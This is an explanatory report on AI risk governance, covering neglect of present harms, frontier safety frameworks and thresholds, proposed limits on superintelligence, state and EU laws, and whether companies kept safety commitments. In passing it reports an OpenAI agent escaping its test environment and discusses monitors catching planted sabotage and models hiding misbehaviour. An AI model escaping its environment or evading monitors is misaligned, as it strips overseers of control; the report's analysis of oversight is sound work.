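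In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) found the same gap with a different method. They searched the technical documents for seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, and the papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025. Discrimination and hate speech were a main concern in the company documents from the start, and misinformation and factual errors also got plenty of attention, but threats to users' minds got very little. Of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025, 10 dealt with cognitive or mental health. Over the whole period, they found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising because AI does the work.

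They suggest five reasons for the neglect:

- Companies attend first to risks that the law already covers.
- They have little commercial reason to make users rely on their products less.
- Mental harm is harder to see than an offensive sentence.
- Researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress.
- Academics tend to follow the industry's priorities.

Fear of extinction isn't on the list. But Chalkidis and Søgaard say that the list rests heavily on their own perception, and they didn't search for loss of control as a topic, so they couldn't have detected it displacing anything. Keywords in company documents are also a weak measure of effort, because a company can mention bias in every system card while publishing almost no research on it. This may be why bias seems well covered in their study and neglected in the other one. Still, if future harms were drawing attention away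 from present harms as a group, it would be surprising for discrimination to be near the top of the list and addiction at the bottom.

### Grants

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a comparison that Erich Grunewald made in 2023, a few months after the extinction statement. Google searches related to AI ethics had held steady or grown, and organisations working on present harms were still raising money. For example, in August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. President Biden's order on AI that October also covered bias, fraud and job losses.

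This was useful evidence against the most alarming version of the claim, that money for work on present harms would disappear at once. It came too early to show much more, because a foundation can take months to decide on a grant and some of the 2023 grants were probably under way before the extinction statement. Work on present harms has found funders since then, including the three philanthropic funders, among them the Omidyar Network, that supported the study by Strauss and colleagues. But one study's funding is only anecdotal evidence, and a proper test would follow the same donors from before 2023 to the present.

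A study of this question would also have to find out what the money would otherwise have paid for. A donor who supports research on superintelligence might otherwise have given to pandemic preparedness, in which case nobody working on bias lost funding. If a foundation moved the same sum out of its civil rights programme, the critics would be right about that foundation.

### The subjects of AI laws

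American lawmakers have written far more about present harms than about loss of control. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, had a language model classify 684 federal documents on AI, both proposed and enacted, by the risks they addressed. The documents run from January 2020 to January 2026. The selection below mixes present and future risks:

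| Risk | Documents that address it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Weak security of AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
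| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Officials and legislators neglected rogue AI and the quality of people's jobs almost equally. Dangerous capabilities did get more attention than discrimination, which gives the critics some support. But Hung and colleagues left out general laws that also apply to AI, such as the ban on discrimination in hiring, so their counts understate the protection people already have. Their totals also combine six years, so they can't show whether attention to one subject rose as attention to another fell.

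Frontier models are a minor subject of state AI legislation. They accounted for 2.9% of the AI bills in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), compared with 9.6% for employment and 8.8% for health. According to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), states had enacted 136 AI-related laws that year by late November, and 65 of them dealt with deepfakes. Only one, California's SB 53, dealt mainly with frontier safety, though New York's RAISE Act followed. These totals depend heavily on which laws are counted. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* lists 27 state laws for 2023 to 2025 because it includes only those that affect private companies developing or using AI.

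Counting laws also gives each one equal weight, though one frontier bill may take up more of a legislature's year than several on deepfakes. Looking at which laws failed is more revealing. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado passed such a law in 2024, delayed it in 2025 and severely cut it back in 2026. Meanwhile, Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill with yearly outside audits. At first sight, this fits the distraction argument.

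The rest of the year's laws suggest a different cause. States enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July, and the most common subject was companion chatbots, with 14 laws on matters such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Only two states had passed such laws in 2025. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have influenced the choice. In December 2025, President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened some states' broadband funding, but exempted laws on child safety. Many legislators therefore seem to have moved from one present harm to another that was politically safer. Broad discrimination bills had already met opposition before the order, and Virginia's governor vetoed one earlier in 2025.

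### Records from inside the companies

There is less public evidence about how companies divide their effort than about any other part of the argument, although the companies could easily supply it. Papers and system cards show only what a company chose to publish. To find out what work it gave up, an investigator would need to know how many people worked on each kind of risk over time, and what the rest of the staff were doing.

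Imagine a company with 1,000 employees, of whom 60 work on present harms and 40 on future risks. Three years later, its records might show any of these patterns:

| | Present harms | Future risks | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 900 |
| Future risks displace present harms | 40 | 60 | 900 |
| Work on future risks expands | 60 | 80 | 860 |
| Products squeeze both | 40 | 30 | 930 |

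An outsider couldn't tell displacement from a squeeze by looking only at the team for present harms, because it shrinks to 40 people in both cases. Someone who saw only the split between the two safety teams would wrongly infer displacement when work on future risks expands, because the share of safety staff working on present harms falls from 60% to 43% even though that team has lost nobody.

Even the full numbers would leave some doubt about the cause. A company might need fewer content moderators because software had taken over the routine cases. Budget requests would help, especially ones that managers refused, along with the reasons they gave at the time. If a team asked for ten more people to work on teenagers' safety, it would be displacement if executives gave those posts to a team studying loss of control, but not if they gave them to a team building a shopping feature.

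Companies should account separately for the computing power they use for safety experiments and the computing power they use to run filters on a live product. They can calculate how much a filter uses when they want to, as Anthropic did for its filter on dangerous biological answers. An annual figure for software that detects suicidal users would allow a direct comparison. OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for research on controlling superintelligence would also be worth studying, because the company's records should show which teams, if any, had to give some up.

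Investigators could also compare companies whose leaders hold different views about future AI risks. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, was sceptical of speculative predictions about AI and said that current problems deserved full attention. Yet Strauss and colleagues report that Meta loosened its rules to allow explicit romantic role-play with its chatbots, even after lawsuits over teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with another company's bots. One company proves little, but if the same held across the industry, commercial pressure would explain the neglect of present harms better than distraction by future ones.

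An embedded evaluator with access to budgets could collect all of this. The hardest part might be classifying staff, because some, such as those who monitor agents, work on both kinds of risk.

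## How a safety standard is specified before the danger is understood

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published a frontier safety framework, starting with Anthropic in September 2023. Most of the others published theirs after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to write one.

People writing a fire code can study thousands of fires, but AI developers writing a frontier safety framework have to plan for disasters that have mostly never happened, caused by models that nobody has built yet. They choose which risks to cover, describe how a model could lead to harm, set a capability threshold somewhere along that path, test models against it, apply safeguards, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

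### Choosing the risks

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains why these policies cover only a few risks. Companies have ordinary policies for the rest, and a framework adds extra scrutiny for risks with four features:

- The model makes the danger worse than existing tools, such as search engines, already do.
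- The harm could be severe and widespread, with many people hurt or tens of billions of dollars of damage.
- There is a credible route to the harm, even if it is unlikely.
- The harm could happen too fast for anyone to respond, or be impossible to undo.

Each condition is reasonable, but together they exclude most present harms. A chatbot's bad answer to a suicidal user can do irreversible harm, but such harms reach people one at a time, and the company can improve the model between cases. A few companies do include some present harms. METR's comparison shows that Nvidia lists large-scale unlawful discrimination among its risks, and that Cohere covers discriminatory outputs and child sexual exploitation.

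OpenAI's treatment of persuasion illustrates the conditions in practice. Its first framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and model autonomy. Version 2, in April 2025, dropped persuasion and kept three categories: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as investigating misuse and banning the use of its products for political campaigning.

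Persuasion fits the fourth condition poorly, because propaganda usually takes time to work and opponents can answer it. It is also hard to show how much a model adds to what advertising agencies and troll farms already do. But manipulating a national election would do severe harm, and few countries would hold the vote again. OpenAI's decision was therefore defensible, but other decisions were reasonable too, and Google still tracks what it calls harmful manipulation. The fourth condition also excludes the slow route to catastrophe that Kasirzadeh described, in which many small disruptions add up.

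Companies and governments also disagree about how much harm counts as a catastrophe. OpenAI's Version 2 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Britain's National Risk Register, which the Forum cites, calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds.

### From a danger to a threshold

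Threat modelling means describing how someone could use a model to cause a disaster. Analysts can start from the disaster and ask how AI might help cause it, or start from what models can do and ask how people might misuse it. For a biological weapon, the attacker has to choose a pathogen, obtain materials and equipment, make the weapon and release it. A model adds little danger if it explains a step any textbook covers, but a lot if it gets an amateur past the step where amateurs usually fail.

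The company then draws a line. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares four kinds:

| Threshold | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Computing power used in training | Easy to count, but a poor guide to what a model can do |
| Capability | Whether the model can help with a dangerous task | Doesn't show how likely the harm is |
| Outcome | Whether someone could carry out a particular attack with its help | Realistic scenarios are hard to write and test |
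| Risk | The probability and size of the harm | Nobody can estimate it reliably |

Most companies use capability thresholds as a compromise, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more informative than computing power. The first biological threshold is similar across companies. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic asked whether a model could "significantly help" people who have a basic technical education, compared with what they could find online in 2023.

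The Forum acknowledges that nobody has defined words like "significant", so each developer has to judge for itself. Suppose a trial finds that a model raises novices' success at a laboratory task from 10% to 15%. One company could call that a 50% improvement and apply its safeguards, while another could call it an increase of five percentage points and proceed without them, and both would have followed their frameworks.

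### Testing, safeguards and the decision

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, describes the later steps in detail. Google tests a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, and tests later versions if they are meaningfully more capable. The testers try to give the model the tools and computing power that an attacker might use, because a model that fails a task on its own may succeed with them.

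Google also sets a lower "alert threshold" to get a warning before a model crosses the main one. Suppose a score of 80 on some test would indicate danger, and new models have been gaining about 10 points between tests. An alert at 70 would give staff one round of testing to prepare. If models start gaining 20 points between tests, one could jump from 65 to 85 without setting off the alert first. Google says it may test more often or move the alert if its safety buffer becomes too small.

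Because no single test can establish whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, developers combine written tests, attempts by experts to extract dangerous help, and uplift studies. Uplift studies compare what people achieve with and without the model. According to the Forum, it is still unclear what combination of evidence is enough. An attacker who gets good advice may still fail to produce a weapon, because they also need a laboratory and materials.

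Safeguards come in two main kinds. Security measures prevent attackers from copying or altering the model's weights. Deployment measures, such as refusals, filters and monitoring, make it harder for users to get dangerous help. When a Google model reaches one of the higher thresholds, called critical capability levels, the company also prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google then decides whether the risk is acceptable, taking into account how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model and what other public models can already do.

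For misuse, Google requires the deployment measures only when it releases a model externally. For AI research and misalignment, it also requires them for high-risk internal use. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model at "High", the lower of its two levels, and during development too for a model at "Critical". Rules that apply only at release would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

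The three companies' policies cover much the same ground, but they differ most on AI that speeds up AI research:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Risks covered include | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misaligned models | Biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
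| How it judges AI research | AI doubles the pace of progress | At "Critical", a superhuman AI researcher, or progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Tests, plus Google's own experience of how much AI speeds up its research |

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet its threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day, it announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

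Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. Declaring a threshold met on the basis of a forecast is cautious, because it avoids waiting for proof that may come too late. But the declaration is hard to confirm or refute. To know whether AI has doubled the pace of research, someone has to estimate how fast the research would have gone without it. The choice of multiple also matters, because a company whose progress had only doubled would be well short of OpenAI's fivefold test.

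### An illustrative calculation

Companies prefer capability thresholds partly because a risk threshold needs numbers that nobody has, such as how many times a year people will attempt a particular biological attack and how likely each attempt is to succeed. If there were 10 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the yearly risk of a successful attack would be about 1 in 10,000.

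A new model triples each attempt's chance of success, which raises the yearly risk from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. If the company will accept an increase of 1 in 10,000, its safeguards must remove half of the added risk.

Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

| Assumption | Added yearly risk | Share that safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2 in 10,000 | 50% |
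| The model doubles the chance instead of tripling it | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| The model also encourages more people to try, so attempts rise to 20 | 5 in 10,000 | 80% |
| Each attempt starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance | 20 in 10,000 | 95% |

In this example, Amodei's estimate that models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success is consistent with anything from no safeguards to safeguards that stop half the added risk.

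Nobody can measure most of these inputs well. People who plan attacks hide them, so the number of attempts is a guess. Successful attacks are too rare to give a reliable success rate. To estimate how much a model helps attackers, researchers can give volunteers harmless stand-in tasks, but volunteers may be less determined than terrorists, and a harmless task may leave out the hardest step. Safeguards are easier to test, although attackers look for weaknesses that testers missed.

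No experiment can reveal the tolerated risk, because it depends on how much danger people will accept in exchange for the model's benefits. It should also depend on the size of the disaster. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 means one expected death a year if an attack would kill 10,000 people, but 1,000 if it would kill 10 million. The Forum says that this decision needs public discussion and shouldn't rest with developers alone, but for now each company makes it, and the people exposed to the risk have no say.

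The calculation is useful even though its answer is unreliable. It shows which uncertainty matters most and forces a company to state its assumptions. A company that writes only that the risk is "acceptable" has chosen values for all these inputs without disclosing them.

### Whether rivals' models count

A company also has to decide what to compare its model with. It can use a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, which keeps the standard the same, or a moving baseline, where it counts only the risk its model adds to what other models already make possible.

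In the example, suppose a competitor has already released an unprotected model that triples the chance of success. Measured against the moving baseline, a second model with the same ability adds almost nothing, so it needs no safeguards. This has some logic, because an attacker blocked by the second company would use the first company's model. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

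Risk can also build up gradually, which the Forum calls "risk creep". If five successive models each add 0.9 in 10,000 to the risk, each stays below the tolerated addition of 1 in 10,000, but together they add 4.5 in 10,000.

OpenAI's policy lets it relax its safeguards if another company releases a comparably capable model without similar protection. It must first confirm that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep stronger safeguards than the competitor. Google considers other public models when it decides whether its own risk is acceptable. A fixed baseline would protect the public better, but only if every company used it, which is another reason to set the standard in law.

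### What companies leave blank

Anthropic's first policy set out safety levels modelled on those for biological laboratories. It described the levels for existing models and for the next, more dangerous kind, but Anthropic promised to define level 4 and above later. Researchers could reasonably say in 2023 that they didn't know how to secure a model far beyond any they had seen. But readers couldn't tell what Anthropic would require for such a model, or whether the company could meet those requirements.

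The company has since replaced much of that structure. Anthropic (2026) lists three new versions of the policy that took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, notes updated thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

Google leaves a different part of the if-then commitment unspecified. It names the thresholds (the "if") in advance but says it may choose the specific safeguards (part of the "then") only when a model reaches a threshold, because it can't always anticipate which safeguards will be appropriate.

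Governments also leave parts of their standards unspecified. In August 2026, the leading American AI companies agreed to a voluntary framework that lets the government review frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the public would not see the framework for the time being. Smaller AI companies were unhappy with the secrecy, and outsiders could not judge whether the standard was strict, lax or mostly unwritten.

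### OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed a standard for systems well beyond any that exist. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that wanting to keep people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under the statement's two principles, the limits should loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

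The proposal goes further than most frameworks because it would limit even an AI system that behaves well. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the reason given, which is that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", even if it is perfectly aligned. People who can't follow what a system is doing have to trust that it is still working for them. The two men wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future.

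*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its test environment. The pause, which the company says came "at a real competitive cost", was given as an example of why the rules should be shared.

Constantin notes that the statement doesn't give a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. Downes (2026), in a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the statement a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That accurately describes what OpenAI had committed to by 30 November, since nobody could break a limit that didn't exist yet. But the proposal includes a way to measure progress, which most calls for a slowdown have lacked.

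### Perplexity

The measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a language model predicts text it has not seen before. Lower perplexity is better. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text.

If the model gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is:

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

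A model that predicts every token perfectly has a perplexity of 1. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in the next, its perplexity is 4, so its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens.

A week before the statement, Pachocki suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use the logarithm of this number to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's scores, although they show competitors where the company stands. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

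If the scores are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model assigned to the correct token rose by only about ten percentage points, from 37% for GPT-3.5, a fluent chatbot, to 47% for the model that did groundbreaking mathematics. Regulators could therefore measure a model's score very precisely and still not know what it can do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores.

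Mowshowitz welcomes the measure but raises two problems. First, it covers only pretraining. Developers now get much of a model's ability from later training and from letting it reason at length before it answers, and Pachocki himself says that such reasoning doesn't lower perplexity. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. A government limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's score would have missed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

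Scores are also hard to compare between companies. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI measures its scores on internal source code, which its competitors can't use. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 100 units. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their losses per token are 1.00 and 1.25. Dividing by the number of characters instead would correct this, but the companies would still have to agree on a secret test text that none of them had used in training.

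METR's Ajeya Cotra rightly called perplexity a natural measure for pacing. One of her colleagues, also rightly, thought it better than measuring computing power, since much recent progress has come from using that power more efficiently. Perplexity looks most useful for alerting regulators when a company's pretraining has improved sharply, so that they can examine the new model before anyone relies on it. If it were the only limit, companies would have a reason to put more effort into the kinds of training it doesn't measure.

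### Monitorability

OpenAI proposes that the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, not on perplexity alone. Monitorability is more directly related to the danger, because a model that predicts well may be harmless, but one that people can't follow could do harm without anyone noticing.

A regulator could test a company's monitoring by planting known misbehaviour. Suppose testers instruct a model to secretly sabotage 200 tasks and mix these with ordinary work. If the company's monitors catch 180 of them, or 90%, the regulator could require 95% before the company trains a stronger model. But the test would measure how well the monitors catch sabotage that people thought of and asked for, and a model that hides something on its own initiative may do it differently.

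OpenAI's more capable models are harder to monitor, so the company would need to set a numerical limit on that difficulty, and it hasn't. The choice is urgent because a company that waits until it has built its next model will be under pressure to pick a limit the model can meet.

### What the laws require

Legislators have mostly avoided choosing capability thresholds themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes the company's own thresholds for catastrophic risk. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar aims. In Europe, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice.

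| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Providers of models with systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| The harm in question | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in the bill as first passed | Large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, with no figure |
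| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York later amended its law to bring it closer to California's. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists New York's deadlines and fines. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

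California's SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe than OpenAI does. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would meet the law's definition but fall far short of the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's. However, the law covers only certain causes, such as help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and a model that evades its developer's control, and it counts deaths only if they result from a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in separate conversations, the law's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover them, although other laws might.

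The American approach also gives companies a weak incentive to make vague promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company is much less likely to be found in violation of a promise to test a model "as appropriate" than of a promise to test it every three months, which it would break by waiting four. The incentive is weak because the largest fine is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue.

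The European code partly avoids this by specifying what a framework must contain. According to METR, signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached yet. This would have made it difficult to leave the next level blank. The code also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that companies must assess, so OpenAI, which signed it, still has to consider manipulation for European regulators even though it removed the subject from its own list.

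### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, examined what the twelve published frameworks committed companies to do. They drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, weighted them, and scored every company on each one. They published the quotation and reasoning behind each score.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had shown on each criterion:

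| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practice from all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers they hadn't already listed. All of them scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate, usually because they relied on words nobody can measure, like "severe" and "acceptable". Their plans for loss of control mostly described research they hoped to do. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audits, and the median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero.

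The researchers scored companies' written commitments, so the percentages don't measure how safe the companies are, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and many scores required judgement. The criteria follow an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's co-authors, so the study partly measures how closely companies follow SaferAI's own view of good practice. The scores also predate the 2026 revisions. Aviation had decades to develop its methods, but the comparison between companies and the best of their peers doesn't depend on aviation. By that measure, the typical company could triple its score by copying its competitors.

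### Evasion or room to learn

A company has good reasons to be vague about some things. Amodei found with Anthropic's own policy that detailed requirements written too early can waste effort. Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds because they leave room to adapt while researchers are still learning how to assess these risks. A precise number can also be worse than no number if people stop looking for dangers it doesn't capture, as they might with perplexity.

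But vague wording is just as useful to a company that doesn't want to be bound. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, often without making clear who has the final say. A company that writes that it "may consider" a pause can then decide against one without breaking its word, however great the danger.

Whether a company's vagueness reflects real ignorance depends on whether it could have been more specific. Even with every company's best practice combined, risk analysis scored only 39% in the study, which suggests that much of the vagueness there does reflect real ignorance. For example, nobody knows how many people will attempt a biological attack next year. Governance reached 75%, because companies can borrow methods from other industries. A company doesn't need a breakthrough in alignment to name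 the person who can stop a training run, or to publish a list of changes whenever it revises its policy, so ignorance is a poor excuse for omitting them.

Google may be right that it can't choose the best safeguard for a model it hasn't built, but it could still say what it will do if no adequate safeguard exists when the model is ready. METR found that eight of the twelve companies had conditions for halting development, and nine had conditions for halting deployment. The most useful conditions would make the halt automatic unless the company could show that it had an adequate safeguard. The company could still learn more before choosing a safeguard, but it would have a strong reason to find one before the model was ready.

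## Have companies kept their commitments when tested?

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, before ever having to act on it.

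Very few commitments about future AI systems have been tested. The clearest cases all involve Anthropic or OpenAI, and the main evidence of whether they kept their commitments comes from the companies themselves.

### Claude Opus 4

By May 2025, Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, for any model that reached the company's first threshold for biological and similar weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4 that month, Anthropic explained that the requirement also applied if it had "not yet determined" that a model was far enough below the threshold. It couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards.

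The company had cleared its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but warned that the next one might need more protection. For Opus 4 it added filters that check questions and answers for help with such weapons, and it offered rewards for finding ways around them. It also listed more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. One control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model. If the weights took up 1,000 gigabytes and a thief could extract only one gigabyte an hour without setting off an alarm, copying the model would take about six weeks, which would give the security team a good chance of noticing.

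Anthropic called the decision proactive because it hadn't established that Opus 4 needed the safeguards, and it reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. But its own rule required the safeguards even when it was uncertain whether the model needed them. That wording probably helps explain why the company kept its promise. If the rule had applied only to a proven danger, Anthropic could have released the model without the safeguards and continued testing.

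Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had made the security standard easier to meet. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. According to Anthropic's changelog, a revised footnote now excluded sophisticated insiders in general and any insider compromised by a state, a change the company described as minor. Any company would struggle to stop a determined employee with access, but such an employee is also one of the more obvious people who might steal a model.

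*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* also accuses the company of changing a commitment in its 2023 policy to define level 4 before reaching level 3. One reader asked whether Anthropic had technically kept its word, since it was treating Opus 4 as a level 3 model without having concluded that it was one. Taking precautions when unsure of a model's level is good for safety, but it can make it unclear which of a company's other promises now apply.

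### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. It considered the old policy a partial success, because the policy had pushed its staff to build better filters and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But the thresholds were far more ambiguous than expected. Anthropic's models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, yet passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

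Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. A company acting alone might be unable to implement the safeguards for higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which says that security against the most capable states' top-priority hacking operations is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

This last reason is the most awkward, because the old policy already said the company should pause if it couldn't provide the safeguards. Anthropic had in effect decided that it might not be willing to pause alone. To its credit, it said so openly and before the situation arose. It could have kept the old structure and defined level 4 so loosely that compliance was easy, but it rejected that option as contrary to the policy's spirit.

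The timing still invites suspicion. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk without waiting for a clear result.

Defenders of the rewrite can point out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. People who thought the pause was an unbreakable promise had overlooked those clauses, although the policy's wording about committing to pause encouraged that mistake.

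Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduces risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and a roadmap of public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but doesn't treat as "hard commitments".

By 2 April Anthropic had met two of the goals. It had launched some ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. These were easy tests, since the company only had to start the projects and write the report. A harder goal is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that beats the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme.

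The same update clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company is free to do so, so the clarification added no commitment. A more substantial change later that month gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

### Clauses about rivals

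An appendix to the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "Commitments Related to Competitors", requires Anthropic, while it has a significant lead, to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained". The duty ends if the lead runs out. With a two-month lead, Anthropic would therefore have to wait about two months at most, however dangerous its model was, and with no lead it wouldn't have to wait at all. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the duty would seldom last long.

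OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a "Critical" model, "irrespective of deployment plans". It lets the company relax its requirements only after another developer has released a comparable model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's duty to delay, by contrast, can lapse just because a rival has caught up, even if that rival is careful.

Both clauses reflect the possibility that a company would achieve little by stopping alone. But each company judges its own position, and two equally advanced companies could each cite the other as the reason to continue.

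### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

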